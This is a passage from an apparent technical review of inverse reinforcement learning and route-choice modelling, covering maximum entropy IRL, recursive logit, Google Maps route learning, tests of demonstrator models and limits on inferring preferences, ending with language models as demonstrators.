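Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the observed route better than every alternative by some margin, so it has no natural way to handle a driver's mistakes. Maximum entropy IRL significantly outperformed all the other methods, but its lead over the softmax over actions was only about one point of shared distance. Its lead in log-probability was larger, at 1.06 nats, which makes a typical real route almost three times as probable. Some of that lead may arise because Ziebart and colleagues divided the probability only among a fixed class of reasonably good routes, to save time and avoid circular routes.

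The same model can infer where a driver is heading. If a driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(d\,|\,A\to B) \propto P(d)\,\frac{z_d(B)}{z_d(A)}$$

where z_d is the desirability function when d is the goal. Since z = exp(−v), the evidence for a destination is the amount by which the trip so far has cut the remaining cost of getting there. If the driver is now 3 units closer to one destination and 2 units further from another, the odds move by a factor of e^5, or 148, towards the first.

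### The same equation in economics

Transport economists usually started from a list of plausible routes for each trip and fitted a softmax over that list. The estimates depend on which routes are listed. In *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) simulated drivers on a small network with 15 routes, where the true weight on travel time was −2.00. With a list of only five routes, the estimation failed to converge and ended at +3.35, which would mean that drivers prefer longer trips.

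Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, avoided the list with a model now known as *recursive logit*. Their driver chooses one segment at a time. The utility of moving from segment k to segment a is v(a|k) + με(a), where v is the weighted sum of features, ε is something that only the driver sees, and μ sets the size of that unseen part. The driver takes the segment with the highest total of immediate utility and future value. If the ε are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the expected value V satisfies

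$$V(k) = \mu\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{v(a|k)+V(a)}{\mu}\right)$$

Setting z = exp(V/μ) gives

$$z(k) = \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{v(a|k)}{\mu}\right) z(a)$$

with z = 1 at the destination. This is the backward pass of maximum entropy IRL, with μ as the temperature. Zimmermann and Frejinger call the two models equivalent and locate the difference in the computation: Ziebart and colleagues approximated the solution by repeating the recursion, while the economists solve the linear system exactly. On the 15-route network, recursive logit estimated the weight on travel time as −2.15, with a standard error of 0.15.

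Estimation is still laborious because the value function has no explicit formula, which *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) identifies as a central difficulty in maximising the likelihood.

### Loops and overlapping routes

Another of Zimmermann and Frejinger's networks shows how a solution can fail to exist. Two roads, of lengths 2 and 6, lead from junction 1 straight to the destination. A third road, of length 1, leads to junction 2. From there the destination is 2 away directly, or 3 away through junction 3, which is halfway along that route. If cost equals length and μ = 1, then z(1) = e^−2 + e^−6 + e^−3 + e^−4 = 0.206, and 66% of drivers take the direct road of length 2.

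Now add a one-way street of length 1 from junction 3 back to junction 1. Drivers can go round this loop, which has length 3.5, any number of times, so z(1) grows by a factor of

$$1 + e^{-3.5} + e^{-7} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-e^{-3.5}} = 1.031$$

The model now predicts a loop in 3% of trips. The sum over a single loop is finite if the loop has a positive cost, but many interlocking loops need a higher cost, as explained in the section on scale. In most networks the shortest loop is a U-turn. According to Oyama, researchers often kept the equation solvable by including only features that drivers dislike and adding a fixed penalty for U-turns. Researchers cannot use such a model to find out whether people like a street.

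Like maximum entropy IRL, recursive logit assigns a third of the drivers to each of three equally good routes, even if two of them share a road. To account for this overlap, Fosgerau and colleagues added a feature called *link size*, which adjusts the utility of segments that many routes share.

Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, instead gave each segment its own scale μ. If the shared road has scale μ, the choice between the two exits at its end adds μ log 2 to its value, and the odds of taking it are 2^μ to 1. That is 2 to 1 at μ = 1, 1.41 to 1 at μ = 0.5, and close to even when μ is near zero. (In this example, the exit penalty that Knies and colleagues estimated does the same job, with κ = 1 − μ.)

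The scales also change what the model predicts when a road closes. In plain recursive logit, the chances of all remaining routes between the same two points rise by the same percentage. Mai and colleagues give an example with six routes in two groups of three, where the routes in each group share their first segment. With the scales, closing the most popular route raises the chances of the other two routes in its group by 151% and those of the routes in the other group by 93%.

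They tested both corrections on the 1,832 car trips from Borlänge that Knies and colleagues later used. Each correction improved predictions on held-out trips, and the two together did best. The estimated scales were smaller on segments that led to more exits, so additional exits added less value than maximum entropy IRL assumes.

With unequal scales, however, the equation for z is no longer linear. Zimmermann and Frejinger cite an application to cyclists on a network of 42,384 links, where plain recursive logit took one hour to estimate and the nested version, with one more parameter, took 336 hours. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen later proposed a model in which a traveller spreads a flow over the whole network at once. Routes that overlap more are closer substitutes, and the model can be estimated with just a linear regression. But the same flows can often be divided into routes in several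 ways, so the model does not determine which routes individuals took.

### Planning on the world's road network

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applied the method to 200 million road segments and 110 million training trips. The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, and car trips averaged about 100 segments. At this size, the hard part is solving the forward problem at every step of learning.

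The backward pass repeatedly multiplies z by a matrix of exponentiated rewards. This is *power iteration*, a standard way to find the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Here that eigenvalue is 1 whenever the sum over paths is finite, because the destination leads back to itself with zero reward. Usually z starts at 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. Each multiplication then makes z positive only on segments one step further out, so a trip of 100 segments needs about 100 multiplications before z at its start is above zero.

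The researchers started instead from the cost of the single best route from each segment, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. In the network with the loop, this gives a starting value of z(1) = e^−2 = 0.135, compared with a final value of 0.212. Starting this way made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy. Arnoldi iteration, a more sophisticated eigenvector method, was accurate near the destination but failed because it often returned negative numbers far away, where z is tiny.

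The study's main algorithm, *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning*, combines deterministic planning with a softmax over all routes. A deterministic planner finds only the best route, which takes little computation but handles noisy drivers poorly. The softmax handles noise well but takes much more computation. The algorithm applies the softmax recursion for H steps, starting from the best-route costs, and assumes that the driver follows the best route after that. With H = 0 it becomes maximum margin planning, with H = 1 the softmax over actions, and with unlimited H maximum entropy IRL. In the network with the loop, the probability of the short direct road is 100% at H = 0, 72% at H = 1, 66% at H = 2 and 64% at H = 3, which is close to the limit as H increases. On real roads, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

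The researchers compared the planners in nine test cities. The table gives the share of car trips in which the model's best route exactly matched the route the driver took. The baseline, which combines travel time with hand-tuned penalties, matched 42.7%.

| Planner | One weight per road feature | One weight per road segment | Segment weights plus a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route only (H = 0) | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
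| Softmax over actions (H = 1) | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

A more flexible cost adds about five points, and allowing for noise in drivers' choices adds between half a point and three and a half points. How the model describes the noise hardly matters. The receding-horizon method beat the next-best method by only 0.2 points (p = 0.051).

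Worldwide, the final model raised the share of car trips whose route was predicted exactly from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24%, but this was measured only in the test cities because worldwide data did not exist. The reported gain of "16–24%" combines these two relative figures. About half of all car trips still differ somewhere from the model's best route.

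A model can also match more routes while giving real routes lower probabilities. Maximum entropy IRL with one weight per feature gave real routes an average log-probability of −4.4. With one weight per segment, it matched more routes, but the average fell to −26.7. Adding the neural network raised the average to −2.9, although the worldwide model reached only −8.2.

Weights for single segments also compensate for mistakes in the map. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map had marked as private because of a gate. The gate was almost never closed, so drivers used the road regularly, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reward is useful for giving directions, but it doesn't measure what drivers like.

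### What the learned costs are good for

Google can compute the cost of every segment once, store the results and answer each request with an ordinary graph search. A learned policy would have to specify a next step for every pair of segment and destination. The search returns the lowest-cost route, which is the same at any temperature, so directions don't depend on the scale of the learned costs.

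City planners who know how many people travel between each pair of places can compute the expected traffic on every road by solving one linear system per destination. The ratio of the weight on time to the weight on money estimates how much travellers would pay to save a minute, and the common scale of the weights cancels.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that such readings need assumptions beyond a good fit. A driver who avoids a toll road may mind the price, have a school deadline, lack a vehicle, not know the road, or be avoiding congestion. A gap in the GPS record can produce the same data. A flexible reward can fit the data whichever of these six explanations is true. To predict the effect of a new toll, planners must also model how traffic changes when everyone responds to it. Tran and colleagues found little evidence on how well learned rewards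 predict responses to real interventions or transfer between networks.

Missing knowledge is a particular problem with ordinary drivers, who know their city less well than taxi drivers do. Suppose a shortcut saves 3 minutes and drivers choose with α = 1 minute. Those who know the shortcut take it 95% of the time. If only 40% know it, 38% of all drivers take it, and the fitted model rates the shortcut half a minute worse than the main road. The model therefore includes a false penalty of 3.5 minutes, perhaps attributed to narrow streets. An app that uses this penalty will keep recommending the main road to the people who would gain most from hearing about the shortcut.

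Navigation data include drivers who simply follow the route the app proposes, so the learned costs may partly reproduce the app's earlier routing rules.

Zimmermann and Frejinger tested recursive logit on drivers who consider only some routes. They generated trips from 12 of the 15 routes in their network, and the model still recovered the weight on travel time (−2.04). But the three missing routes were so poor that fully informed drivers would have taken them only about 0.3% of the time, so the test provides little evidence about drivers who overlook a good route.

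One remedy is to model what drivers believe. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) points out that most learning-based methods do not try to recover the costs drivers perceive. *Modeling Route Choice with Real-Time Information* (2020) includes the driver's information in the state, along with location and time. The driver then chooses a plan that can change as news about travel times arrives. Since the driver cannot control that news, the next state is uncertain again, and an observer has to hold the dynamics fixed to avoid modelling a driver who can control traffic.

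## Testing whether the demonstrator fits the model

OptV returns a cost for almost any set of transitions, even when the demonstrator behaves nothing like an LMDP agent. As Dvijotham and Todorov note, OptV does not use the information about which starting state led to which next state, so an observer can use these pairings to test the model.

### The pairing test

The formula for optimal behaviour in an LMDP can be written as

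$$\frac{u^*(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)} = \frac{z(x')}{G[z](x)}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's probability of making a move divided by the default probability of that move. Dividing this ratio for one destination by the ratio for another gives their relative desirability. If the demonstrator fits the model, the result is the same from every origin that leads to both.

Suppose that North Street and South Street both lead to a market and a park. An uncontrolled walker goes to the market half the time from North Street and 80% of the time from South Street. An observer records 90 departures from each street by two walkers, Ann and Ben:

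| Origin | Default odds of market to park | Ann: market, park | Desirability of market ÷ park (Ann) | Ben: market, park | Desirability of market ÷ park (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Street | 1 | 60, 30 | 2 | 70, 20 | 3.5 |
| South Street | 4 | 80, 10 | 2 | 70, 20 | 0.875 |
| Total arrivals | | 140, 40 | | 140, 40 | |

Ann and Ben have the same arrivals and departures, so OptV gives them the same value function, with the market log 2 = 0.69 nats better than the park. This value function fits Ann exactly. Ben seems to find the market much better than the park when coming from North Street and slightly worse when coming from South Street, which no single z can produce.

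A chi-square test shows whether a gap like Ben's could be due to chance. The test statistic is the sum, over the four cells, of the squared difference between the observed and predicted counts divided by the predicted count. For Ben, it is 16.25. If the model were right, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of samples, and 16.25 in fewer than one in 10,000.

The threshold depends on the number of independent checks in the data. This number is the sum of (exits − 1) over all origins, minus the number of possible next states, plus the number of linked groups. The two streets give 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 check. The three-state example and the corridor give none, and an open grid with eight neighbours per cell gives about six per cell.

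Ben's result doesn't show which assumption is wrong. If an uncontrolled walker on South Street goes to the market only half the time, Ben fits the model perfectly, with a ratio of 3.5 from both streets. The way from South Street to the market may instead be steep, so that the cost depends on the move. Or Ben may set out from South Street mostly on days when he wants to go to the park, so the state should include his goal. The observer can check for a missing goal by splitting the departures from each street by where Ben was before. If the model is correct, where he was before makes no difference to where he goes next.

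### New trips and new layouts

The usual test is to predict trips that the observer did not use for fitting, but the score needs a baseline. If Ben keeps walking as before, OptV's model gives his new moves an average log-probability of −0.57, compared with −0.61 for the default and −0.53 for a table of his past frequencies from each street. The model therefore captures only half of the possible gain over the default. A model that keeps scoring well below such a table as the data grow has the wrong form.

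Comparing average statistics is a weaker check. Levine and Koltun learned rewards from 13-second recordings of people driving in a simulator and compared the resulting paths with held-out recordings. For an aggressive driver, the learned path averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour and the person averaged 158.2. For a tailgating driver, the averages were 97.5 and 115.3, and the learned path spent no time just ahead of another car, while the person spent 7 seconds there. The learned reward reproduced the tailgating but missed some of the person's other driving.

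Good predictions in the same environment are weak evidence that the costs are right, and testing the demonstrator from new starting states is not enough either. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward that ranks policies correctly in one environment still does so when only the starting states change, but may not when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

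A stronger test is therefore to fit the cost, change the layout, and predict the new behaviour without refitting. The observer has to specify the default for the new layout in advance, because a default chosen afterwards could absorb any error. If the model predicts new trips well in the old layout but fails in the new one, the cost probably includes something specific to the old layout. For example, if the cost falsely penalises a shortcut that most drivers did not know about, the model would fail in this way after someone put up a sign.

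### Options that are nearly the same

A softmax over whole routes gives three nearly identical routes, together, three times the probability of a single equally good one. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose this way, recruiting 80 people online and excluding three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle and two equally long routes around it, one on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group, of 37 people, had two more routes on the right that were very similar to the original one.

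Given the first group's preference, the softmax predicts that 23% of the second group will go left. If people treat the three routes on the right as one option, the predicted share is 47.5%. Of the 37 people in the second group, 15 (41%) went left. A chi-square test rejects the softmax (6.27, p < 0.05) but not the alternative (0.72, p = 0.4). With so few people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the effect of the extra routes could be anywhere between none and most of what the softmax predicts. People also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

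Their model, LESS, divides each route's weight by the number of similar alternatives:

$$P(\zeta) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\zeta))}{\sum_{\zeta'} s(\zeta,\zeta')}$$

where R is the total reward and s measures how similar the features of two routes are. Compared with the trajectory formula of an LMDP, this amounts to a default that gives each route less probability the more crowded its neighbourhood is. But an LMDP's default is a product of probabilities for single steps, so it cannot always reproduce such a distribution.

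Duplicates also distort inference. The softmax assigns a demonstration with many close alternatives a low probability under every reward, and an observer using it learns too little from that demonstration and too much from one with few close alternatives. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that inference worked best when the observer assumed the model that had produced the data.

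Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a seven-joint robot arm carrying a coffee mug. To infer a reward, the algorithm compared each demonstration with a sample of alternative trajectories, and they measured how much the inferred reward changed from sample to sample. For the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, and the two models were equally consistent with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the softmax was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could not measure accuracy.

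An observer who can run experiments can reuse the online study's design by measuring how often people choose each of two options, adding near-copies of one, and comparing the new shares with both predictions.

### Errors that repeat

In a softmax model, mistakes are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who has taken route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. Most people would expect A on the fifth day, but if the reward is known, the softmax model still predicts B because past choices don't affect its prediction.

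Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax to whole policies, as Tolpin does, and update the policies' probabilities after each observed choice. Suppose that B is better than A by 1, that α = 1, and that the commuter has one of two habits, taking A on 90% of days or taking B on 90% of days. The softmax over actions gives A a probability of 27% every day. The softmax over habits gives A a probability of 35% on the first day and, if the commuter takes A on the first four days, 90% on the fifth.

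Repeated errors matter even more when the reward is unknown. Suppose the observer initially thinks it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. After four days of A, the softmax over actions gives odds of 55 to 1 that A is better, because it treats the four days as separate decisions. The model with habits gives odds of only 2.2 to 1, because it treats them as little more than one decision, the choice of a habit.

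They tested this on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the softmax model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The model over policies learned about each pair only during a game of about three minutes, but it did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players. Most of the players' actions were to stand still, which the softmax model predicted badly. With those actions excluded, it did better but still worse than the other two models. The reward was known throughout, so the study doesn't show that the model over policies infers rewards more accurately.

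One can test for repetition by finding the states that each person left more than once and counting how often their second choice there repeated the first. If the fitted model gives two options 70% and 30%, independent choices would repeat 58% of the time. A much higher rate means that most of the variation is between people, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of people than to the number of steps. The count doesn't show whether people differ in their habits or in their costs. Changing the layout may help distinguish the two, since people often keep a habit after the reason for it is gone.

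### Short horizons and false beliefs

A demonstrator may choose well among nearby options without planning the whole route. Levine and Koltun simulated such a demonstrator by starting from random actions and improving them until no small change helped. Maximum entropy IRL and OptV did not learn the right policy from these demonstrations, even with 64 of them. Levine and Koltun's own method did. (OptV's failure was partly due to its value features.)

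In real data, if a demonstrator plans only a short way ahead, the fitted costs depend on how far away the destination is. An observer can check for this by fitting the costs of the same streets separately from short and long trips and comparing them. People who put too much weight on immediate costs fail the same test. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, but research on people often finds that neither assumption holds.

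A false belief can look exactly like a preference. Suppose the walker at the station thinks the park gate is open one day in four, when it is open three days in four. The walker then expects the park to take 25 minutes and almost always takes the road, which takes 18. At α = 1, the walker's choices imply that the park is 7 minutes worse than the road. An observer who knows that the park takes 15 minutes on average therefore infers a cost of 8 minutes for the road, 10 less than the true cost. The observer can distinguish a false belief from a preference by telling the walker the real odds and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

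Beliefs also change as people learn. An observer can check for this by comparing costs fitted to the first and second halves of the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's errors assumes their policy stays fixed.

### Which wrong assumptions leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper asks when an observer with a wrong model of the demonstrator still recovers a useful reward. There are two standards. The weaker is that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger is that it ranks all policies in the same order. With unlimited data, they prove the following:

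| Observer assumes | Inferred reward keeps the optimal policies | Inferred reward keeps the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Not guaranteed, even if the assumption is right |
| Softmax over actions, each scored by its best continuation | If the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If only the temperature is wrong |
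| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If only the temperature is wrong |

The middle row is encouraging because the errors can have almost any pattern, as long as the best action remains the most common one in every state. This condition excludes the commuter who usually takes the longer route, and a short-sighted walker. It also excludes some maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, because a preference for states with many exits can make a worse action the most common one.

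No row allows for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that even a tiny mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to an error of at least 0.5.

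A potential term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), leaves behaviour unchanged only if γ is the true discount factor. If the observer assumes 0.95 but the true value is 0.94, a bonus of 0.01 × Φ(s') remains for reaching s', which is 10 when Φ(s') = 1,000. Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. If the observer assumes two outcomes are equally likely, rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 for them cancel, but if the first outcome's true probability is 0.51, they average 20.

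They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can change the inferred reward almost completely. With α = 1, if one of two options is worth 0.01 more than the other, a softmax demonstrator chooses it 50.25% of the time, so a small bias in the data can reverse the inferred preference. The error scale ignores the size of rewards, so it counts this reversal as a maximal error. In practice the reversal does little harm unless someone later gives the learned reward a much larger weight.

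These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of them. They do not analyse LMDPs, where state costs rule out most potentials. But the cost estimated from an LMDP can still be sensitive to the assumed discount factor. The estimate contains the term w/γ, where w = γv, so an observer who assumes γ = 0.99 instead of 1 overestimates each state's cost by w/99. This is 0.03 nats in state A of the three-state example, but about 1 nat in a state with w = 100. An observer who only wants to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment can ignore such errors, because the estimated cost still reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.

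### Preferences or irrationality

The tests so far can show that a model is wrong, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can show that one is right. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Behaviour reveals only the result of applying the planner to the reward, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

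Suppose a walker tries the park gate every morning. The usual explanation is that they want to get home quickly and plan fairly well. But these explanations fit equally well:

- The walker wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The walker is rewarded for each action they actually take, and plans only one step ahead.
- The walker is penalised for each of those actions, and always picks the worst available action.
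- The walker wants to get home as late as possible, and plans as badly as the usual explanation says they plan well.

Preferring simple explanations does not seem to rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The first three explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are close to the simplest possible. The fourth is about as simple as the usual explanation, because it only adds two minus signs. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, since it has to specify which actions were mistakes and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann offer evidence for this last claim but no proof, and the argument depends on the programming language.

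Observing the walker in more environments does not reveal the sign of the costs. In every layout, an LMDP agent who minimises a total cost of q + KL behaves exactly like one who maximises a total cost of −(q + KL), so both pass the pairing test and every test on new trips. These tests can reject the LMDP model, but if the walker passes them, inferring the sign of the costs still requires assuming that the planner minimises rather than maximises the total.

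Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they define what counts as a mistake. They do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes and so must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A few of these might be enough. Assuming that a demonstrator is more likely to choose a better action than a worse one already excludes the walker who wants to be late.

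Others propose learning the planner from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour that may be suboptimal in any way. This avoids assuming a particular planner, but it requires training examples with known rewards. Those rewards come from outside the behaviour, so the approach is consistent with the impossibility result. It also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when their rewards are unknown as they do in the training examples.

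### Language models as demonstrators

Language models are useful test cases because researchers can read the probabilities of their actions and sometimes know the training reward. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the rewards learned from human feedback as opaque and suggests examining them with inverse reinforcement learning. It proposes cognitive models as a benchmark for how robust learned rewards are to different assumptions about how the demonstrator thinks.

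The pairing test does not work on text. If a state is everything written so far, it has only one possible predecessor, so no two origins share a next state and the number of checks is zero. But if developers fine-tuned a model with a known reward and a KL penalty for departing from a base model, the trajectory formula predicts

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{text})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{text})} = \frac{r(\text{text})}{\alpha} - \log Z$$

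for every response to the same prompt, where Z is a constant for that prompt. If one plots the left side against the reward, the points should lie on a straight line with slope 1/α. Points far from the line are texts that the tuned model produces more or less often than its reward justifies. Training may have stopped before reaching the optimum, or the model may have picked up habits that the reward did not ask for. An observer who inferred a reward from this model's behaviour alone would mistake those habits for part of the reward.
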